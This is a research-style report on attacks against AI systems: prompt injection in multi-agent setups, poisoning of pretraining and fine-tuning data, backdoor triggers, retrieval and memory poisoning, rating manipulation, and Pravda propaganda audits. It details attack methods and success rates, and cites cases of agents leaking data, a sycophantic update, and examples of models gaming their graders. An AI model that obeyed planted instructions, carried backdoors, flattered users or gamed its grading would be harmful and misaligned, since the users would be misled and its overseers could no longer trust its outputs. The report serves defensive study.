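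An attacker can also influence which branch of its plan an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's original plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site without taking any action outside the plan.

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. That suits an employee's personal assistant, but anyone can type into a public help desk. The ministry would therefore need rules that limit what each applicant can do, whatever the plan contains. Tallam and Miller also describe indirect leaks. If a program makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

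The protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction, which the database agent and the coordinator both handled as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary, which carried the instruction, in its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treats requests as trusted, so the agent followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

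Their solution gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the receiving planner never reads the data channel. Across 949 test cases per model, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the two channels. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The job-applicant case is therefore better evidence of the flaw than the 0.2% success rate.

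### What the five-nation guidance recommends

The joint guidance came out on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of its two American authors. The others are the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies. Their main advice is to give agents the least access they need, never broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend that organisations:

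- keep a list of approved tools and versions, with plain descriptions that avoid persuasive language
- separate agents that do different jobs, and control what passes between them
- stop agents from changing their own permissions or writing to their own logs
- require a person's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, with the system's designers deciding which actions those are
- begin with little access and expand it only as the agent proves reliable.

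The agencies advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. They give no measurements and their scenarios are invented, so evidence for each recommended measure has to come from elsewhere. The results above support several of them. The OpenClaw trials support using limits enforced by software rather than warnings in the agent's instructions, and the CaMeL experiment supports controlling what passes between agents.

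Governments may struggle to follow the advice about sensitive tasks. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The invented ministry's help desk handles letters about people's housing and money, so anyone following the advice strictly would not let an agent handle them.

### Do tight permissions defeat the purpose?

People use agents to save work, but every restriction or approval adds some of that work back. GOV.UK Chat's 15,000 questions in seven weeks come to about 300 a day. If an official spent one minute checking each reply, the checks would take five hours a day. Approvals also protect nobody when people stop paying attention and click without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and Zhang and colleagues found an OpenClaw user who gave up on the approval system because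 it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

Asking for approval less often should reduce fatigue. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read open data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before they change the user's own files, and requiring strong approval only for actions such as payments or external email. They work for a security company and have not tested the scheme on CaMeL. For the help desk, software could send answers that only quote published guidance, and officials could check only the replies that draw on an applicant's file.

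Another option is a filter that interferes less with the agent's work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model remove suspicious instructions from everything a tool returned. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, and the agent with GPT-4o still completed 74% of tasks, compared with 54% for CaMeL. But they warn that such benchmarks use weak attacks, and adaptive attackers have beaten many filters. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared defences on newly written cases. PromptArmor, another filter, completed 90% of tasks and let 7.5% of attacks through, while CaMeL completed 27.5% and let 2.5% through. These rates would fit a test of 40 cases, in which PromptArmor would have let through three attacks and CaMeL one, so the difference in security is much less clear than the difference in usefulness.

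Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that restrictions make agents less general, but argue that the trade is worthwhile. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models, but describe ten narrower agents, including a customer-service chatbot and a booking assistant, that could do useful work under their designs. This is the most convincing reply for services like the help desk, which loses little by being unable to email strangers. It is less convincing for an assistant whose job is to read anything and act on it anywhere. Such an assistant may lose less from restrictions as models get better at planning, as the strongest models did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but so far the loss is still substantial.

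## How much poisoned training data does it take to corrupt a model?

An attacker who only wants a model to produce nonsense after a chosen phrase may need just a few hundred poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Making an agent reliably run the attacker's commands has so far taken far more text. In both cases, the attacker plants the text months before the service opens and never has to send the service a message.

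### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a few hundred web pages in a training set each contain the same odd string of characters followed by random words. Predicting random words after that string reduces the model's error on those pages, so training adjusts the weights to make that prediction more likely. The model learns this pattern the same way it learns that "sincerely" often follows "Yours".

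The odd string is the trigger, and the random words are the hidden behaviour. Training on clean pages does little to undo this association, probably because those pages rarely contain the trigger and so give the model almost no examples of other text following it.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger, and a well-chosen trigger is practically impossible to guess. Trying all of the roughly 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters would take more than four years at a million a second. Guessing a similar string doesn't help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their triggers, the poisoned models mostly behaved normally.

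### The 250-document experiment

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) ran the study together. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and trained three models for every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

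Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the attack's effect partly because they could measure it right after pre-training. Anthropic points out that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. At the ministry, one letter containing the trigger could make the model produce gibberish instead of an answer about late grants.

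To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. If the tokens in a text have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 50 is about as uncertain as an even choice among 50 tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

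The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up about 0.00016% of its training text. The table gives the same calculation for each model size. The last column shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training set, the share assumed in an earlier study.

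| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets would by themselves protect developers. Filling 0.1% of the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example would take about 6.5 million documents. But a larger training set doesn't offer this protection if attackers need only a fixed number of documents. It may even help them, because a developer who gathers more text also takes in more pages that strangers can edit.

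The evidence that it takes a fixed number of poisoned documents is good for the model sizes tested. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, the effect was weakest in the smallest model. The backdoor took hold after a model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text lay between them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples still determined how well the attack worked.

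Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. The point about access is fair, but one long page may not work as well as many short ones. Models learn from examples in batches, and in the German experiment, corrupting the model took more poisoned examples when a single batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to be trained on the pattern at several steps.

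### Harmful behaviour and later training

The study left open whether the number stays fixed for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Such a backdoor might not survive, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

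Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour in models that also went through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data for the usual later stages of training, which turned the models into agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, they can change what it does to the machine without changing the planted command.

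Some models had a rare string as their trigger, which the attacker would have to get the agent to read. For others, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so the company's own staff would supply it during normal work.

The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once. With the company-name trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the command and scored about as well as clean ones.

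The wording of the poison made a large difference. When the planted documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the company-name trigger with the command, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts for the largest model. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the connection as a fact, in the style of technical notes. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a reply the model has memorised, but does not correct false information it has learned about which command a situation calls for. The more effective documents also resemble ordinary documentation, which is a problem for developers.

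A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean later training, at least in small models. But the 250-document figure does not carry over to this kind of harm, because the 0.1% dose was roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full dose. A spy might accept 1.4%, because one success can give control of a machine, but this result is weak evidence about what a few hundred documents could do.

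Poisoning worked better on larger models, even though all three models trained on the same amount of text. That is a bad sign for commercial models, which are far larger, but nobody can safely extend a trend from three small models that far.

Later training does remove some backdoors. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made an attack work on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Training on clean human preference data then disabled a backdoor of this kind. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived training on preferences from the same public collection, probably because these preferences teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but contain little about file paths and commands.

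### How planted text gets into a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get a developer to collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be too expensive or raise copyright problems. Anyone who trains a model on such a list downloads the pictures later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the person who uses it see different pictures. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large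 image datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in any one of the ten datasets they studied, depending on the dataset.

Their other attack, frontrunning, works on text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process went through articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before its turn, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues report that those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is a larger share than Hu and colleagues needed, but an attempt on that scale would probably draw attention, while slipping in 250 documents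 would be far less conspicuous.

Some of these weaknesses are now smaller. Six of the ten datasets adopted fingerprint checks, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. Carlini and colleagues also added support for such checks to the most popular download program and warned Wikipedia about its snapshots. But fingerprints don't protect against a page that was already malicious when the crawler first visited it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. Getting access to training data, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main obstacle, is therefore hard but possible.

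None of the state-backed operations described earlier planted a backdoor through training data, and the researchers who study the method report only their own experiments. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no state has tried, because a successful backdoor stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

The method also suits a state better than a criminal gang. The attacker has to wait for a crawl and then for months of training, with no guarantee that any planted page gets through. Once the model is public, the attacker can easily check whether the attack worked by typing the trigger into a chat window. A government could keep repeating this for years. Russian content networks already publish web pages in bulk, although they do it to spread claims rather than to plant triggers.

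### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and outsiders can sometimes add to them directly, as they can with the rated conversations that the ministry's contractor uses. Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, by training it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

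Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a certain first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name, and to none of the others.

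Lists of numbers can pass on a language through what researchers call subliminal learning, which requires two models with the same starting weights. Clean data can make poison more effective even without subliminal learning. In another experiment, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples with obsolete 19th-century bird names took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean examples with bird names still in use today raised the rate to 71.9%.

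In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for judging its work, under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When normal answers made up four-fifths of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. This second model's rate was only 4.5% under an ordinary system prompt, so nothing unusual would have shown up in a routine test.

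Clarke and colleagues think the clean data works by removing an ambiguity. Every poisoned example in the German experiment contained both a task, continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, the name. The model could learn to link the German influence to either one. It tends to learn the link to the task, which is more prominent, so the influence doesn't show in conversation, where nobody is asking for numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

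They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the match makes their explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

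The formula also accounts for two other results. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the clean data was unrelated to the poison (*q* = 0) and the German disappeared. However much clean data there is, *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), so the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment.

This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. Their training sets already contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful questions that had no trigger and were refused, so the contrast between triggered and untriggered questions was present even without clean data.

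Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and an image classifier, and did not test pre-training. But their result poses a problem for the ministry's contractor, because other applicants' conversations are the kind of clean data that strengthens the poison. They share its task and format but lack its trigger. If the contractor took the precaution of training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone, it might see no odd behaviour and approve the batch.

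### Checking the data and the finished model

In 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its international partners published guidance on protecting the data used to develop, test and run AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it includes recommendations on data provenance (a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since), digital signatures and trusted infrastructure.

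A signature lets a developer confirm who released a dataset and that nobody has altered it since. It would reveal changes an intruder made to stored files, and fingerprints for each picture would detect replacements served by an attacker who bought expired domains. Neither would stop poison that was already in the data when its publisher signed it.

Records of origin are more useful against that kind of poison, if the developer acts on them. A contractor that notes which account supplied each conversation can limit how many it takes from any one account, and remove them all if the account later looks suspicious. The limit helps because the attack depends on the number of poisoned conversations. A state could get around it by opening hundreds of accounts, but that takes more work and gives the contractor more to notice. For pre-training, Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources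 and giving less weight to anonymous web pages, which means training on less of the web.

Filtering works better on poison that looks like junk than on poison that reads like normal prose. A text-quality filter might well remove pages of random tokens, though Souly and colleagues did not test whether their documents would get past one. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes training samples that seem harmless to both human inspectors and automated safeguards. An imperfect filter also helps less when an attack needs only a few documents. If an attacker publishes 2,500 pages and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 are left.

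In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a screen similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen but still make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately made the test favour the attacker, and screening is one of several defences at Anthropic. Outsiders would not normally be able to practise against a developer's private screen, so the result is better evidence that the screen has a gap than that an attacker could easily find it.

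Newer methods estimate how an example would affect the model instead of judging its content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how training on each example would change the model's weights and looks for examples that push the model in an unsafe direction. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors, which is fast enough for most fine-tuning sets. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether training on many examples similar to a given one would contribute to misalignment. Both methods are more promising than searching for offensive words, but they score examples individually, so they may miss the effects Clarke and colleagues found, which appear only when particular examples are mixed.

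Deduplication would stop an attacker who posts the same page 250 times, but probably not one who varies the text. The documents in the 250-document study differed in their openings and their random endings. Hu and colleagues used documents written by a language model, covering thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

Searching a finished model for triggers is the least developed of these defences. NIST notes that most existing methods were designed for image classifiers, and Souly and colleagues mention backdoor detection for language models only as a direction for future work. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to plant the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. But this helps little until developers have tools that can find an unknown trigger. Searching the training data may not work either, since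 Hu and colleagues cite research in which the trigger never appeared there explicitly.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to do, whatever caused it. The narrow permissions that protect the help desk from a planted letter would also stop a harmful command from a backdoor, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. They would not stop a backdoor that works through the reply, such as one that gives a false eligibility rule whenever an applicant mentions a particular town. The official who reads the drafts would have to know the rule well enough to spot the mistake.

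## Can the data a running service looks up or remembers be corrupted?

An attacker can corrupt the documents a service looks up, the notes an agent keeps from earlier conversations, and the user ratings an operator uses to retrain its model. None of these attacks requires access to the model's weights. A document planted in a search index can change the next answer, whereas poisoned training data takes months to have any effect. Researchers have carried out all three attacks in experiments. Outside the laboratory, the best-studied case is a network of pro-Russian websites whose false claims sometimes appear in chatbots' answers. Researchers disagree about whether the network's operators were targeting chatbots.

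### How a planted document reaches an answer

A search index returns the passages whose lists of numbers are closest to the question's. If *v*(*Q*) is the question's list and *v*(*T*) a passage's, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*Q*, *T*) = *v*(*Q*) · *v*(*T*) / (|*v*(*Q*)| × |*v*(*T*)|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the question and the passage are barely related. It reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true, so a forged notice about grant deadlines can score as high as the real one.

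A planted document works only if the index selects it and the model then bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They can conflict, because a copy of the question would score highly in the search but contain no answer. Each planted text in the study therefore had two parts, one that resembled the question and one that led the model to the false answer. The text doesn't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions may miss it.

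In one test, researchers used a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and added five planted texts for each target question, about 0.0002% of the collection. They assumed the attacker could not inspect the search system or send the model questions. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. The size of the collection offered little protection because the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill all five places.

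The attacker in that experiment knew the exact question in advance and could plant as many texts as the system would retrieve. Later researchers have relaxed both assumptions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) catalogues other methods that aim a small set of texts at a range of likely questions.

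*ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document per question, but presents the false answer as news. The document mentions the previously accepted answer, gives an invented reason why it changed and attributes the change to supposed authorities. This attack had the highest success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model. It would suit an attack on a help desk, where rules do change and a letter about "the new deadline" looks normal. The test was small, with 100 questions per dataset and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It also used only samples of the full collections, so a planted document competed with fewer others.

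*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks on standard question sets and on expanded versions of the same sets. The attacks worked well on the standard sets and much less well on the expanded ones, probably because more genuine passages competed with the forged ones. An attacker should therefore do best on subjects the store holds little about.

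### False memories

An agent's memory works much like a search index, except that the agent writes many of the entries itself. It saves a record of a task, retrieves that record when a similar task comes up, and may then save the new result as well. So one false entry can produce others, and it remains after the conversation that created it ends.

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant such an entry. One agent in the study answered questions about hospital records. It saved its reasoning to use as examples for later questions, in a memory shared by all users. The attackers could only ask questions. They added text to their questions that led the agent to record a false link between two patients, then repeated the process with less and less added text until the saved records looked like ordinary questions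 with slightly odd reasoning. When another user asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve these records and fetch the second patient's data instead.

The attackers got the false reasoning into memory in over 95% of attempts, and on most datasets more than 70% of the later questions were answered wrongly. But the memory was nearly empty when they started. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found the attack far less effective on health-record agents whose memory already held genuine records.

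The weakness has appeared in a commercial product as well as in research agents. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it send the text of later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the text out.

If the ministry's help desk kept a separate memory for each applicant, a false entry would affect only the applicant who planted it. A shared memory of past answers would be more useful to staff but much more dangerous, because a false entry planted by one applicant could corrupt the answers given to others.

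### Dishonest ratings

Ratings change the model's weights only when someone retrains it, but they give any user a small influence over what it learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker got the model to give a false reply sometimes and a normal one at other times, and rated the false ones up or the normal ones down. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to give the false reply to people who had never seen the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to teach a model invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits.

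A large service can dilute one user's votes with millions of others, so the experiment is a better guide to small services than to ChatGPT. But even honest ratings can do damage on a large service. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It later explained that the update had, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The ministry's contractor, who trains only on conversations that users rated as helpful, could make the same mistake and produce a model that tells applicants what they want to hear.

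### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has no connection with the newspaper of that name, is a group of about 90 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Most of its articles come from Telegram channels and Russian state media, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025). The evidence ties the network to Russia more firmly than to the Russian state. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes the network's founder as a web developer who once worked briefly for a state IT company in Crimea.

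NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. *The Pravda Network*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that an online counter the lab runs with the Finnish company Check First showed a total of more than 3.7 million when it started in April 2025. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* gives a total of 5,089,708 by 8 August, and ISD gives about 6 million for November. The network therefore added about 1.4 million articles in the four months before August. The total is in the millions either way, but if the network was publishing at anything like that pace early in the year, NewsGuard's figure for 2024 is probably too high.

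Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This is one reason to suspect the articles are meant for software.

Audits have produced very different estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers and debunked them in 48%. Another 18% of answers were inconclusive.

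A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to back up a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

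In the newest audit, in July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the false story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Ordinary search results failed to challenge the falsehood more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed most often.

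Another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, did better than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues measured. The foundation is under sanctions and was linked to the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, summarises a study by the British think tank Demos that collected 3,000 answers about the foundation's claims. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), the questions covered 50 claims from only ten articles, a narrow basis for a general rate.

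| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 questions on Pravda's claims | 5% of answers supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 15 false stories from three states | About a quarter of answers failed to debunk the story or were muddled |
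| Miller, 2026 | 5 models, claims from another Russian operation | 16.6% served the operation's aim; 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source |

The auditors chose different questions and counted failures differently, so we can't tell from the table whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. The table is also a poor guide to what ordinary users see, because few of them ask about such claims.

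### Targeted, or just short of other sources?

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models pick it up. Its members write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that Pravda is doing this, though they claim only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues prefer to explain chatbots' use of Pravda by data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds Pravda because it finds hardly anything else.

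Their best evidence is that all 34 citations of Pravda came from the ten questions about narrow claims, which produced 320 answers. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited Pravda. They argue that successful grooming would have led to citations across all kinds of question.

That inference is weak because planted text in the retrieval experiments also works best where few genuine passages compete with it, so both explanations predict the same pattern. Their other argument is stronger. Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not the Western press has covered it, and an operation trying to exploit data voids would choose its subjects more carefully.

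The two explanations are also compatible, as Lawfare suggests. The network's claims seem to get through where reliable sources are scarce, and the volume of its output makes it likely that a Pravda page will be there. Consistent with this, a working paper cited by NPR found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

The evidence that the operators intend this is weaker than the evidence for other Russian propagandists. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that with enough Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, June 2026) reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. According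 to Diario Financiero's Spanish version of the report, *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, a plan for Germany involved 200,000 web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. Bloomberg confirmed from internet records that 42 of the websites shown in the files had existed, which would be hard to fake. The files are good evidence that a state contractor wants to influence chatbots, but its plans are poor evidence that it succeeded.

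Pravda's text may also be reaching models through their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in the Common Crawl archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned these pages, because the large open model it used was trained on text from before most of them existed. Its tests on older propaganda showed that a model does not necessarily learn text that is in the archive. The model completed one article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

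A government that controls its country's press may not need a special operation to influence AI models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a public training set matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. State media outlets write mainly for human readers, so their influence on models comes from the volume of text they publish rather than from an attack.

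### Model collapse

Propagandists and many other people now use AI to write more of their articles, so a growing share of the web is model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained on text from earlier models gradually lose variety, which the paper calls model collapse. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, and later models produce increasingly uniform or nonsensical text.

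The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual kind of grant, and a model writes 1,000 sentences, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does and the next model trains only on those sentences, neither it nor any model after it learns about the grant. Imperfect models also add errors at each step.

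Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Perplexity on genuine text rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Developers can keep the real data they have already collected, so it is unrealistic to assume that they discard nearly all of it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple regression model where every round adds the same amount of data, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds *n*. If the data accumulates, the error grows only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times its starting value. After ten rounds, the error is 10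 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Small language and image models also did not collapse in tests that kept the real data. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

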